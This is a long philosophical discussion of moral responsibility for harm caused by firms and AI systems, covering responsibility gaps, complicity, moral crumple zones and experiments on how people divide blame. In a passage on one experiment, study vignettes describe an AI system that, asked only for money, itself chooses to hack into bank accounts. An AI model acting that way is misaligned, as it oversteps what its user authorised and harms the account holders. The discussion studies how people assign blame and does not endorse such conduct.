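List believes that a company can be responsible for harm, but only if it meets the conditions for responsibility. He therefore rejects the inference that, because nearly two hundred people died and no individual seems to bear enough responsibility, the company must bear the rest. If a hurricane does enormous damage for which people bear little responsibility, he observes, it does not follow that the hurricane is responsible. The same is true of a simple robot or an animal, even though both can act.

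Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, make a more radical criticism by denying that there is any shortfall to make up. They argue that a bad event does not create a fixed quantity of responsibility that must go to somebody, and they think Pettit and List assumed that it does when worrying about deficits in individual responsibility. Whether or not the earlier work assumed this, List calls the inference from gaps to collective responsibility a non sequitur in his later chapter on group responsibility. But the criticism also applies to his definition of a gap, because the word "fully" implies that some amount of responsibility would be full.

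The philosopher Hein Duijf suggested to List that if responsibility gaps are undesirable, a theory that produces them may need revising. One could revise it by recognising groups as responsible, by expecting more of individuals, or by denying that the apparent gaps are real. Braham and van Hees take the second approach when they claim that board members should sometimes vote strategically.

Pettit similarly argues that if firms could not be responsible, people would set them up to do harm for which nobody could be blamed. Bhargava and Velasquez answer that anyone who founds a company for that purpose is to blame for doing so. Their answer covers companies set up to avoid blame, but not harms like the ferry disaster, where there is no sign that anyone had arranged the company's affairs to escape it.

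### Whether only people act

In *Why Corporations Are Not Morally Responsible for Anything They Do* (1983), Manuel Velasquez argued that an act belongs to whoever forms the intention and carries it out by moving their own body. A firm has no body and acts only through people, who can refuse.

List accepts that a firm can do nothing unless its members do something, but he denies that the firm's actions are therefore theirs. A person's actions depend entirely on the visual cortex, the cerebellum and the muscles, but none of these is the agent. Members, unlike muscles, are agents themselves, but List replies that if some small agent took over the work of a person's cerebellum, the person would still be the one who acted. He also cites Virginia Held, who pointed out in 1970 that an organised group is more than a list of its members, because a description of it has to include their method of making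 decisions. If an organised group is responsible for something, it does not follow that each member is, as it would for a random crowd.

Bhargava and Velasquez grant for the sake of argument that firms have beliefs and intentions, but claim that firms would still almost never be to blame. They argue that either some of the people who carried out the act are to blame, or none of them is. If some are, the firm has an excuse because it could only do what its members made it do, like a person whose brain an evil neuroscientist has altered so that no other choice is possible. If none of those people is to blame, we cannot infer that the firm did it just because it seems to have done so.

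The comparison with the neuroscientist is doubtful. The neuroscientist interferes from outside with a mind that was already working, whereas a firm thinks by means of its members and their procedures. If depending on one's parts were an excuse, nobody would ever be to blame, since everyone depends on a brain. The excuse does fit some cases, but most corporate harm is not like them. If two executives falsify the brake tests and so deceive the company's own safety board, for example, the company is a little like the neuroscientist's victim. When no member is to blame for an act, French's structure gives at least a partial test of whether the firm did it. By that test, the scooter company itself shipped the scooter, because its authorised board followed its official rule.

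The two authors also say that if every member of a racist group gave up their racist beliefs, they would begin to remove its racist policies too. Perhaps they would, but this could take years. While an old rule about who can get credit remained in force, the firm would keep turning customers away for reasons that no one in it still accepted.

### Whether blame requires feelings

Some critics accept that firms act and can even tell right from wrong, but deny that they can properly be blamed. The legal scholar Amy Sepinwall holds that moral agency is not enough for blameworthiness, because only a being that can feel guilt is a proper target of blame. She argues that firms cannot feel guilt because they have no emotions. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Amy Sepinwall on Blame Emotion and the Corporation* sums up her conclusion as "Corporations are not blameworthy."

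In an article for INSEAD Knowledge, Sepinwall gave two reasons why emotion matters. First, knowing right from wrong requires the ability to imagine being on the receiving end, which in turn requires experiences of one's own. Second, the practice of blaming seems to assume that its target can feel bad. If the first reason is right, firms are not moral agents at all, so the case for separating agency from blame rests on the second. The first is also easier to answer. People in the compliance office can imagine going over the handlebars, and if the company's rules give weight to what they report, the company has access to that knowledge through them. But a company does not obviously feel bad through its employees in the same way, since an employee's distress about the scooter is the employee's own.

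Björnsson and Hess (2017), in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, accept much of this. On their view, as LeBar (2019) reports it, full moral agency requires the ability to act freely and to recognise moral considerations, and also "certain reactive attitudes, in particular those of guilt and indignation". Reactive attitudes are the emotions with which people respond to good or ill will, in others or in themselves. LeBar stresses that the firm itself must have them, not just its employees. Björnsson and Hess think it can, because a firm can be in a state with the same causes and effects as guilt, and these are what matter. Guilt arises when an agent recognises that it has done wrong, and it disposes the agent to admit the wrong, make amends and behave differently, even to its own disadvantage.

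A company's remorse can be fake, since it may apologise only because its lawyers recommend it. People fake remorse too, and others judge it by what they do later. The scooter company would do most of what guilt makes a person do if it recalled the scooter before anyone forced it to, paid the riders, and changed the voting rule so that three split votes could no longer pass a product. Publishing an apology while keeping the rule would fall short of that.

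Stephanie Collins, in *Organizations as Wrongdoers* (2023), offers a way to include feeling in an account of corporate blame. Collins treats an organisation as a material thing whose parts include people, so some of what happens in their minds when they act in their roles can belong to the organisation too. On this view, an agent can be blameworthy only if it is capable of being aware of itself as a wrongdoer. A firm can have this awareness through a member who takes up its point of view and thinks, in effect, "we did this, and it was wrong". An employee who joined a month after the scooter went on sale can think this without feeling any personal guilt, which suggests that the awareness is not just a private emotion, though it is less clear that it belongs to the company. Critics will say that any feelings involved are the employee's own feelings about the company, and Collins's answer depends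 on her account of what companies are made of.

Björnsson and Hess's substitute for guilt is good enough if the purpose of blame is to demand that the wrongdoer admit the wrong and change, but not if the purpose is to make the wrongdoer suffer, because a state that merely works like guilt need not hurt. Most blame probably has both purposes. Sepinwall's argument therefore shows that blaming a firm lacks something that blaming a person has, but not that it is senseless. The argument also does not affect answerability or liability, so the riders may still ask a company without feelings for an explanation and for money.

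### Whether blame falls on the innocent

Another objection is that punishing a firm also harms people who are not to blame. If a court fines the scooter company, the money comes from its shareholders, from customers who pay more, and from employees who lose their jobs. Velasquez gives the example of the cleaning staff, who are unlikely to have had much to do with the wrongdoing. The legal theorist John Hasnas, whom Bhargava and Velasquez quote with approval, concedes that the threat of punishing everybody makes people keep each other in line, but he objects that it is unjust.

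This objection applies more to punishing firms than to blaming them. The riders can blame the company without taking anything from its cleaners. Ordinary punishment also hurts bystanders. A thief's children suffer when the thief goes to prison, and nobody infers that the thief was not to blame. But the thief bears most of the punishment. When a firm pays a fine, people bear all of it, and if Sepinwall is right about feelings, the firm itself does not suffer. The objection is therefore more serious for firms, and it matters when choosing a penalty. List suggests restrictions on what a firm may do as well as fines. An order that stopped the company from selling scooters until someone had the power to veto an unsafe one would still hurt its employees, but it would target the rule that caused the harm.

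Velasquez has two more worries. The first is that if people blame the company, they may stop looking for the managers who did wrong. This is a real temptation, but it does not follow from the view that a firm can be to blame. List insists that a firm's responsibility adds to that of its members and does not replace it. The second worry is that if people come to see the company as a whole person, they may begin to sacrifice its members to its interests, as some theories of the state once recommended. This assumes that anything that can be to blame must also have interests that matter in themselves, which the three conditions do not imply.

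### Holding a firm responsible before it is fit

Pettit, and later List and Pettit, argued that it can make sense to hold a firm responsible even if it does not meet the conditions, as the ferry company perhaps did not. Their developmental rationale compares this to how parents hold a child responsible for breaking a promise when the child only half understands promises, partly because this is how children come to understand them. Pettit expects that a finding against the firm as a whole, and not only against its managers, will give shareholders a reason to set up checks on the board, and that shareholders of similar firms will learn from the finding.

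Bhargava and Velasquez class this as a kind of deterrence. As an argument about blame, it has the same flaw as the inference from gaps, because treating the ferry company as responsible could be useful even if the company was not responsible. But under this rationale, holding a company responsible does more than put pressure on it. A tax on every accident would also put pressure on a ferry company, which might respond by buying insurance. When people demand that the company justify itself, somebody has to answer for the whole company, so a company that expects such demands has a reason to appoint a person who can find out what its ships are doing and correct any problems. When this works, the company develops the capacities that would make later blame deserved.

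Fitness to be held responsible also comes in degrees. A company with no one in charge of safety may still have directors who could appoint someone. If people have repeatedly asked the company to explain its safety record and it has done nothing, it is to blame for that inaction, even if it could not have judged whether each sailing was safe. The developmental rationale therefore has some bearing on real blame, but only for what a firm does after it has had the chance to improve. For a first disaster at a firm that lacked the relevant capacities, the rationale supports only treating the firm *as if* it were to blame.

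List would rather assess organisations before they cause a disaster. He proposes that society should license powerful organisations in high-stakes settings only if they can show that they have procedures that make them fit to be held responsible, and money or insurance to pay for the harm they do. If the ferry company fell short, List concludes, nobody should have allowed it to run a ferry service. A firm that had passed such a test could not easily plead later that it had been unable to judge its own conduct. The test would have to be demanding, though, because a regulator can quickly check that a company has a compliance office but needs much longer to find out whether the office has ever stopped a ship from sailing.

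## How responsibility reaches the people involved

The scooter company acted only because people did things on its behalf. Whether or not the company is to blame as well, the injured riders will want to know which of those people they can blame. List holds members responsible for what a group does only to the extent that they played one of three roles:

- an enacting role, like that of a manager who carries out the act knowingly, willingly and without coercion
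- an authorising role, like that of a director, owner or regulator who permits it
- a design role, like that of a founder or policy maker who set up the organisation that did it

### An engineer, a director and a founder

Suppose the safety board has passed the scooter in its three split votes. Tomas, an engineer, signs the certificate that releases the first thousand scooters from the warehouse. Helen, a director, approved the launch after reading a report that showed only that all three parts had passed. Victor, the company's founder, wrote the rule that a product ships if every part passes. Tomas enacted the sale, Helen authorised it, and Victor designed the procedure that led to it.

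Blame still requires knowledge and control, so this doesn't settle how much any of them is to blame. If Tomas signed after hearing that all three board members thought the scooter was unsafe, he is seriously at fault, though less so if his manager had threatened to dismiss him. Helen did not know how the votes had split, but she could have found out with one question, and asking such questions is part of a director's job. Victor's case is harder to judge because his rule works well for most products, he may never have heard of the discursive dilemma, and later directors could have changed the rule at any time. He would be more clearly to blame if he had chosen the rule so that nobody would ever have to vouch for a whole product.

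The three roles leave some people out. Suppose a shop mechanic noticed frayed brake cables and told nobody. He did not carry out the sale, approve it or design the procedure. He is to blame for keeping quiet but not, on List's account, for what the company did. That seems right for a mechanic, but less so for a chief engineer whose objection would have stopped the launch. Perhaps people with that much influence authorise whatever they choose not to oppose.

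List gives the same three roles for AI systems. The operator enacts; the owner, provider or regulator authorises; and the manufacturer or software designer designs. But somebody always has to carry out a firm's decisions, even if that person is innocent, whereas an AI system can run with little or no human input once in operation. If the company let a program release its scooters, nobody would be in Tomas's position, and the riders could hold responsible only the people who had approved or built the program.

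### Many hands and complicity

Large companies may have hundreds of people in each role. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about public officials. He rejected the quick solution of blaming whoever is at the top. That person often could not have known about or prevented what happened far below, and leaders who publicly take full responsibility may end the inquiry while facing few consequences themselves. He also rejected blaming everyone equally, which ignores the difference between Helen and the company's receptionist. Thompson preferred to consider people one at a time, asking what each contributed and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses it.

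The philosopher Christopher Kutz argued in *Complicity* (2000) that people are accountable for a harm that others cause if they intentionally take part in causing it, however little they add. His main example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that the city would have burned even if any one crew had stayed behind. If people were responsible only for the difference they made, hardly any of the airmen would be responsible for anything. Tomas meant to do his part in putting the scooter on sale, so on Kutz's view he is accountable for the sale, even if a deputy would have signed had he refused.

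This may include too many people, since the receptionist also intends to do her part in the company's work. Kutz can reply that what others may demand of a person depends on how that person took part. The riders might reasonably resent Tomas but expect only regret from the receptionist. This is plausible, but then complicity determines only whether people are accountable. How much blame they deserve still depends on what they knew and could have done.

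### Whether blame comes in shares

Responsibility for a harm is probably not a fixed sum that the contributors divide among themselves. If it were, Tomas could reduce his share of the blame by persuading a colleague to sign the certificate too, which is hard to believe. Responsibility gaps would also be impossible whenever at least one contributor was fit for blame, because the shares would always add up to the whole.

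Robert Nozick rejected this picture in 1974, denying that responsibility is like a bucket that holds less once someone has taken some out. If two people push an occupied car over a cliff, each is responsible for the death, and neither can claim to deserve only half the blame. But a gap does not necessarily close as soon as one person is fully responsible, because "fully" can mean either responsible for the whole outcome or as blameworthy as anyone could be for it. A manager at the ferry company might be responsible for all 193 deaths, yet only mildly to blame because his own carelessness was slight.

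List's definition treats a gap as a shortfall in total responsibility, but the total can also be too large. If ten executives each knowingly approved a scooter with no brakes, their combined blame would far exceed that of one person who had sold it alone, yet nobody would conclude that any of them deserved less blame.

To show that a gap remains, we can compare the most blameworthy person at the ferry company with the lone owner imagined earlier. The owner would be gravely at fault, while perhaps nobody at the company was. This gap can exist even if blame is not a sum, and ten slight faults do not fill it. Compensation is different because the riders' hospital bills are a fixed sum. If Helen pays them in full, Tomas owes the riders nothing more for their treatment.

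### People who never organised

The three roles exist only in organisations, but Virginia Held argued in 1970 that a random collection of individuals can sometimes be morally responsible. If the passengers in a train carriage watch one man attack another, and could easily restrain the attacker together, they are responsible for not doing so, because it is obvious what they should do. In another of her cases, three strangers find a man trapped under a collapsed building. They disagree about how to free him, do nothing, and he dies. Held thought the strangers could be responsible for failing to form a group that could choose a method, even though they might not be responsible for failing to use the best one, which was not obvious.

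Stephanie Collins objects that a duty needs somebody who can decide to fulfil it, and three strangers have no way of making decisions as a group. In a 2013 article, Collins argued that each stranger instead has a separate duty to take steps towards forming a group that can act, and to adjust those steps to what the others do. For instance, one stranger might offer to lift one end of a beam if someone else lifts the other. Once the group exists, it can have a duty to rescue the man.

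Gunnar Björnsson, who defended the idea of corporate guilt with Kendy Hess, thinks that people can share an obligation without forming an agent. Suppose three factories each pour waste into a river, and any two loads are enough to kill the fish. Each owner can truthfully say that the fish would have died anyway. On Björnsson's view, the owners still share an obligation to keep the fish alive if they would have lived had all three owners cared about the fish as much as they should. The owners can therefore be jointly to blame for the dead fish, whereas on Collins's view they are to blame for not trying to organise. Björnsson's view fits better with what people who fished there would say. But it makes each owner's blame depend partly on how much the other two cared, since an owner whose neighbours behaved well would have killed nothing.

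These views matter when many separate users or firms run AI agents that together cause a harm. Suppose a hundred pharmacies each let an AI agent order their stock. A delivery is late, every agent orders a little extra to be safe, and the hospitals run out of an antibiotic. The shortage would still have happened if any one pharmacy had not ordered extra, and the pharmacies shared no plan in which any of them could be complicit. If nobody could reasonably have foreseen the shortage, nobody is to blame for it, just as nobody is to blame for List's freak stampede.

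By the second shortage, the pharmacies know what their agents do in a crisis, and each could share its order data or ask a trade association to agree on a cap. If they do none of this, Held could blame the pharmacies as a collection, Collins could blame each pharmacy for taking no steps, and Björnsson could blame all of them together for the shortage itself. If most of the agents come from one supplier, that supplier can see the pattern and bring the pharmacies together more easily than any pharmacy can, so it bears more responsibility. A million private customers with shopping agents cannot easily find each other, so their duties may amount to little more than reporting problems and accepting a limit when someone proposes one.

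Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, draws on Iris Marion Young and Karl-Otto Apel, who both thought about responsibility in this forward-looking way. Young worried that if responsibility means only liability for one's own acts, people can escape it by pleading ignorance, hiding behind an employer, or saying that competition left them no choice. She proposed that everyone whose actions help sustain an unjust process shares responsibility for changing it. Apel held that people are jointly responsible for discovering problems and for making sure someone is assigned to solve them. His second demand is more useful here because, under it, the pharmacies would have to put someone in charge of preventing shortages. But if everybody shares the responsibility, a patient without antibiotics still does not know whom to ask for an explanation.

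### The moral crumple zone

The people who get the blame may not be those who deserve it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a complex automated system fails, and so protects the system and its makers. The term refers to the crumple zone at the front of a car, which collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which compares AI failures with older disasters, applies the idea to the crash of an Uber test car and finds the same pattern in accounts of Chernobyl that put much of the blame on the plant's operators.

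Elish attributes the blame pilots receive after aircraft accidents to certification, which covers the autopilot but not how pilot and autopilot work together. If the autopilot performed as certified, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed. An investigation can therefore blame the pilot even if no one is trying to protect the manufacturer.

The person in the crumple zone may still have done something wrong. Uber's test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while its safety driver was looking at her phone. Prosecutors charged her but decided that Uber was not criminally liable. She was at fault, but Uber had given one person the tedious job of watching a car that usually drove itself. Some firms help such supervisors with software that recommends decisions or blocks dangerous ones. *Don't blame me* (2026) warns that when this software is wrong, it may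 undermine the supervisor's responsibility, which depends on knowledge and control and was the reason for having a human there.

### Experiments on who gets the blame

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) tested how people divide responsibility between a worker and an AI system. Across four studies, 1,801 participants read about a two-member bank team that had made a mistake with loan applications, such as discriminating against some applicants or lending people more than they could repay. One member was a human employee, and the other was either another employee or an AI system. The story did not indicate which member had made the mistake. Participants then moved a slider between the two members to show who they thought was responsible.

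Participants held the human worker about 10 points more responsible, on a 100-point scale, when the worker was paired with an AI system rather than a human colleague. The difference ranged from 7 to 14 points and appeared whether participants imagined being the worker or judged someone else. The effect was about as large for a trivial filing error as for falsified finances. In the first study, participants who imagined working with an AI system rated their own responsibility at 48, compared with 41 for those who imagined working with a colleague. Neither group took most of the blame, but participants shifted less of it onto an AI system than onto a colleague.

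In the study that measured perceived autonomy, participants' belief that the AI system had less autonomy than a human colleague statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect. Whether they thought the system had a mind did not explain it. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) found that people who see a mind in an AI system blame it more, but participants in those experiments did not have to divide responsibility within a team.

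The slider made participants divide a fixed amount of responsibility between the two team members, so they could not blame the bank or the company that built the system. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, instead used a separate scale for each party. Their 122 students read about a medical chatbot whose dangerous advice had put several people in hospital and killed one. On average, the students rated the company's responsibility at about 70 out of 100, the chatbot's at 49 and the patients' at just over 40. These ratings add up to far more than 100, so people do not treat responsibility as a fixed sum unless the question forces them to.

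A court dividing damages does have to make the shares add up. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 mock jurors to divide the fault for harms involving AI between the victim, the user, the firm that deployed the system and the system itself. About a third put some of the fault on the AI system in at least one case. The researchers then explained that the law does not allow this and asked everyone to divide the fault again. Three jurors who had given identical first answers about a leaked manuscript then disagreed about where the AI system's 15 per cent should go:

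| | Victim | Firm | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| First juror, second answer | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Second juror, second answer | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Third juror, second answer | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

The first juror moved all of the AI system's fault to the firm. The second increased everyone's share in proportion. The third gave the firm less than before and more than doubled the victim's share. In 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI system, the victim's share, the user's share or both rose noticeably. In 26 verdicts, they rose by more than a proportional increase would explain. This is good evidence that a firm does not automatically take on the blame for its AI system. The evidence that jurors are unfair to victims is weaker, because in two of the four cases the researchers wrote the story so that the firm did not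 cause the harm, and some jurors may simply have changed their minds.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, used stories in which an AI system hacks into bank accounts, and varied whether the user or the system had chosen to do so. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 and the AI system's at 47. When the user had asked only for money and the system chose the method, the ratings were 50 and 74. People therefore assign blame according to intention and choice, which most philosophers would also consider relevant.

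Other changes in the story affected ratings in ways that are harder to justify. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer that had skipped its security tests, ratings of the user fell, although the new story also said the user had left the system unsupervised. Ratings of the AI system barely changed. When they described the system as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out, the user's blame dropped from 50 to 28. The compared groups were recruited for different studies, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution. But if the effect is real, a company could make the people who use its AI look less responsible just by describing one system as a team of agents.

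Some experiments have found that working with AI reduces the blame on humans. According to *Hiding Behind Machines*, people may judge a delegator less harshly for a bad outcome if the task went to a machine rather than to another person. This need not contradict the lending studies, because the loan officers shared the task with the AI instead of handing it over. If both results hold, using AI could shift blame away from managers who delegate work and onto the employees who do it alongside the machine, much as Elish feared.

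Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, found that calling an AI an employee can shift accountability away from managers. They gave 813 managers documents that contained errors, and said that the drafts came from an AI tool, an "AI employee" called ALEX-3 or a human employee. The managers then divided 100 points of accountability between themselves, their team, the organisation's leadership and the AI system. Overall, calling the AI an employee rather than a tool made no significant difference to how they divided the points. But managers whose own firms already listed AI agents on their organisation charts took about 9 points less accountability for an AI employee's work than for an AI tool's, and gave the AI system about 8 points more. They were also worse at finding the errors. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, reports that one firm in the research has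 an AI agent called Kevin, and people there ask why Kevin made a mistake when something goes wrong.

Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI partner with a human one, while Wiles and colleagues compared two descriptions of the same AI. Perceived autonomy may explain both results. When people see a program as a tool, they think only the human has a choice, but giving the program a job title can lead them to think it has choices too. Wiles and colleagues' result comes from a minority of the managers, so it does not show that most people would react the same way.

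Experiments of this kind can show that people's judgments change when nothing relevant has changed, but they cannot establish how much blame a manager or a loan officer deserves, since most participants could be wrong. The managers reviewed identical drafts and had the same duty to check them, so if giving the software a job title changes how responsible they think they are, at least one of the two judgments is mistaken. The lending studies give a less clear result, because replacing a colleague, who can be to blame, with a program that perhaps cannot be changes something relevant. Nyilasy and colleagues think participants should have split responsibility evenly, but if the loan officer did nothing wrong and the program is not a moral agent, neither is to blame, and participants could not give that answer on the slider.

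A fair judgment of the loan officer depends on whether she could see why the program rejected people, whether she had the time and authority to overrule it, and whether anyone at the bank had tested it for discrimination. If she could only click "confirm" on two hundred decisions a day, she carried out the bank's policy in little more than name, and the applicants should direct most of their anger at whoever approved the program and designed her job.

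## Whether AI opens a responsibility gap, and whether an AI system can fill it

Suppose the bank removes the loan officer and lets its lending program approve or reject applications on its own. The program keeps adjusting its rules as borrowers repay or default. After a year it is turning down almost everyone from one immigrant neighbourhood, including people with good incomes. A human officer who did this would be to blame for discrimination. But the engineers tested the program for bias before its release, the managers read the results before they bought it, and nobody told it to take neighbourhoods into account. The rejected applicants may have no one to blame.

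### The argument from unpredictability

Matthias was thinking of machines like this in 2004. As *Find the Gap* explains, he was concerned with learning systems that act with little human supervision and change their behaviour in response to what they encounter. His argument has five steps:

1. People are to blame for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it.
2. People do not have enough control over a machine if they cannot predict what it will do.
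3. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot predict what it will do once it has learned from its surroundings.
4. So they are not to blame for what it then does.
5. The machine is not to blame either, because it is not a moral agent.

So when such a machine does harm, no one is to blame. In a passage that List quotes, Matthias says the manufacturer is "in principle" unable to predict the machine's behaviour, so more testing would not solve the problem. He thinks society cannot realistically give up such machines, and concludes that it faces a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

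Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. He argued that the more autonomous a weapon is, the less responsible its designers and commanders are for what it does. He also argued that the weapon cannot be responsible, because nobody can punish it, and that it is unfair to hold an officer entirely responsible for acts she could not control. An army that uses such weapons is therefore unfair either to the people the weapons may kill, for whose deaths nobody would properly be responsible, or to the officer who takes the blame. Unlike Matthias, Sparrow concluded that people should not use the weapons.

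Both arguments depend on the claim that unpredictability removes control, and with it responsibility. This is their most doubtful premise.

### Whether unpredictability excuses anyone

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, gives a counterexample. A driver with epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver could not have predicted when the seizure would come or controlled the car during it, but knew that a seizure was possible and chose to drive anyway. Most people would hold the driver responsible. Similarly, the owner of a self-driving car cannot predict which accidents it will have, but knows, or should know, what kinds of accidents cars have.

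This shows that unpredictability alone is not an excuse, and List agrees, but it does not show that somebody is always to blame. If the driver had gone ten years without a seizure and a doctor had said it was safe to drive, it would be hard to justify blame, even though some risk remained. The chapter says that people who take a risk are responsible for it, but on that principle every careful motorist could be punished for an unavoidable accident. It seems more accurate to say that people are to blame if the risk they took was unreasonable. Discrimination is a well-known danger of lending programs, so the bank was probably at fault for testing its program only before release when it knew the program would keep learning. If it had tested every month and no known method could have detected the pattern, it would have a good excuse. The chapter accepts that there may be a responsibility gap when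 nobody could have foreseen the harm.

AI systems are unusual in that even a carefully made one may make an error no careful person would. A self-driving car might mistake the side of a white lorry for open sky and drive into it. A human driver who did that in good light would be to blame, but engineers who had tested the car over millions of miles might not be. All three of Himmelreich's conditions could then hold even though nobody had been careless. When a brake cable snaps, by contrast, nothing has acted, so no one asks whether a human in its place would have been to blame.

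### Whether a gap would matter

Some philosophers doubt that a responsibility gap is a problem. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener counts Peter Königs among them. According to *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?*, Daniel Tigard thinks there is no gap to bridge once we are clear about the concepts involved.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* considers two things that people might lose if no one were to blame. One is prevention, since punishment discourages people from repeating a wrong, though an engineer can correct a faulty program without anyone being punished. The other is respect for the victim, which punishment expresses, though people also express it in other ways, such as by holding a funeral.

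The point about prevention is convincing only if somebody has a reason to look for the fault. A bank will quickly correct a program that loses money, but it may take much longer to notice one that only wrongs the people it rejects. The funeral is a weak comparison too, because mourners can honour the dead without saying that anyone wronged them, whereas the rejected applicants want the bank to admit that they should have got their loans. Still, the bank can admit this, reverse the decisions and pay compensation even if no person there deserves blame, so a gap in blame is much less serious when somebody is willing to do these things.

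### Too many people to answer

Victims may want an explanation as much as someone to blame. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* distinguishes the culpability gap that worried Matthias and Sparrow from accountability gaps, which arise when people cannot trace or explain what a complex system did. Kiener argues that if responsibility means answerability, AI leaves too much of it rather than too little.

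Kiener holds that people are morally answerable for a harm, even if they are not at fault, when they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. He borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. The driver is not to blame, but it would be callous of him to say that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care. Kiener explains this with the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason we fail to act on remains as a reason to do the next best thing. For example, a parent who had reason to take the children to the beach today but did not should take them tomorrow or at least apologise.

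In one of Kiener's AI examples, Carol writes software that makes a car speed up when the road looks clear, and Dan, who owns the car, fits fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly on wet roads. One foggy day the sensors mistake a brief gap in the fog for a clear road, and the car accelerates, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Carol and Dan were both obliged to guard against crashes, so both must answer for this one, along with any testers, regulators and interface designers who contributed. Kiener thinks this creates a dilemma, because it is impractical to hold so many people answerable but arbitrary and unjust to single out a few.

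The dilemma seems less serious than Kiener suggests. Punishing one person for what many did is unjust, but being the first person asked for an explanation is a small burden, and that person can say who knows more. Kiener himself suggests that people in suitable positions could come forward and take responsibility.

Whether answers are enough is a harder question. Kiener replies that a gap exists only if responsibility is both absent and needed. He doubts that anyone would need blame under a fair system of answerability, unless the answers revealed a fault. This is plausible for the lorry driver, whose accident is over. But even if an engineer at the bank truthfully tells the applicants that she took every precaution, the program may continue to reject other applicants.

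### Control gaps

The main problem may therefore be the program's behaviour rather than the lack of anyone to blame for it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) take this view in *Artificial agents* and argue that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. They define a gap as a case in which an artificial agent, such as a machine or a firm, does something for which blame is fitting, but no human being can be blamed for it. If blame is fitting, they argue, there is a reason to blame someone, and there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible. So whenever blame is fitting, it must be possible to blame someone, and there can be no gap.

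This does not hold if a firm is a moral agent. Blame can then be both fitting and possible even though no human deserves it, because the firm does. The definition is contradictory only for agents that are not fit for blame, like the lending program. Himmelreich's definition avoids the contradiction because it requires only that a human who had done the same would be responsible, not that blame is fitting. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that a human adult is the wrong comparison for a machine that lacks moral agency. A young child would be a better one, and nobody thinks that something is missing when a young child is not to blame. This is a good answer to anyone who infers from the comparison with adults that somebody must be to blame. But banks don't let young children decide on mortgages, and people would blame a bank that did.

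Veluwenkamp and Hindriks could accept this, because they think people often overlook indirect blame. A drunk driver may be unable to steer but is to blame for getting into the car. Similarly, the designers, managers and regulators who make it possible for a machine or a firm to act may be to blame for harm far from them. In other cases, they think, there was simply an accident and blame is not fitting.

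They propose to look for control gaps instead. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. An agent has a control gap if it can cause things to happen but has less moral control over them than it should have, or at least should imitate. This is the case when it exposes others to more risk than is morally acceptable for an agent of its type. A drunk driver has a control gap, but a sober driver dazzled by the sun does not, even if both hit someone. The acceptable risk may be lower for machines than for people, so a car that drives slightly better than most humans could still have a control gap. The gap exists before anyone is hurt, so an inspector could find it in time to prevent harm.

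The people who build, manage and regulate artificial agents have what Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call a duty of moral control, a duty to make sure that there are no such gaps. They describe four ways to fulfil it, which might look like this for the lending program:

- securing moral agency: engineers turn the program into something that can recognise unfair treatment and stop it, if they know how
- meaningful human control: loan officers understand why the program rejects people and have the time and authority to overrule it
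- safety engineering: the program shuts down automatically if rejections from one neighbourhood pass a limit
- social control: regulators forbid such programs to decide on mortgages, or require outside certification

The same methods work for firms. For example, the door indicator that one of the ferry company's captains had requested would have been a piece of safety engineering.

This approach is more useful to a regulator than a theory of blame, but it does not fully solve Matthias's problem. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks hold that if an artificial agent has a control gap, the people behind it have failed in their duty and are in principle to blame. But Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also accept that ignorance is an excuse if it is nobody's fault. If a program is far too dangerous to use but no test known at the time could have revealed this, it has a control gap, yet the people who released it have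 an excuse. No one is then to blame for exposing others to an unacceptable risk.

### Whether the AI gap is an old problem

Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the responsibility gap reduces to one of two familiar problems, depending on how we understand AI agency. If we look for responsible individuals, we face the problem of many hands, and if we stop looking for them, we have to accept that collectives may be responsible.

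Most AI systems have many makers and users, and *Find the Gap* observes that these people rarely have roles in which those harmed can call them to account. But the problem of many hands doesn't seem to explain every responsibility gap. One person could write a learning program alone, run it at home, and be unable to foresee the harm it does. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* also distinguishes the two problems, using the Herald of Free Enterprise ferry disaster as its example. Several people were responsible, and the difficulty was finding out who they were and how much each was responsible for. In a true responsibility gap, an inquiry could establish every fact and still find nobody responsible.

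### Firms and AI systems

If no human is to blame, perhaps the AI system is. List explores this possibility by comparing AI systems to firms, which many philosophers already accept as moral agents. Firms and AI systems are both non-human agents that pursue goals and can do great damage. He suggests that a firm is a kind of AI system that runs on people instead of electronics. If agency depends on how a thing works rather than what it is made of, a machine that met the same conditions as a responsible firm would be just as fit for blame.

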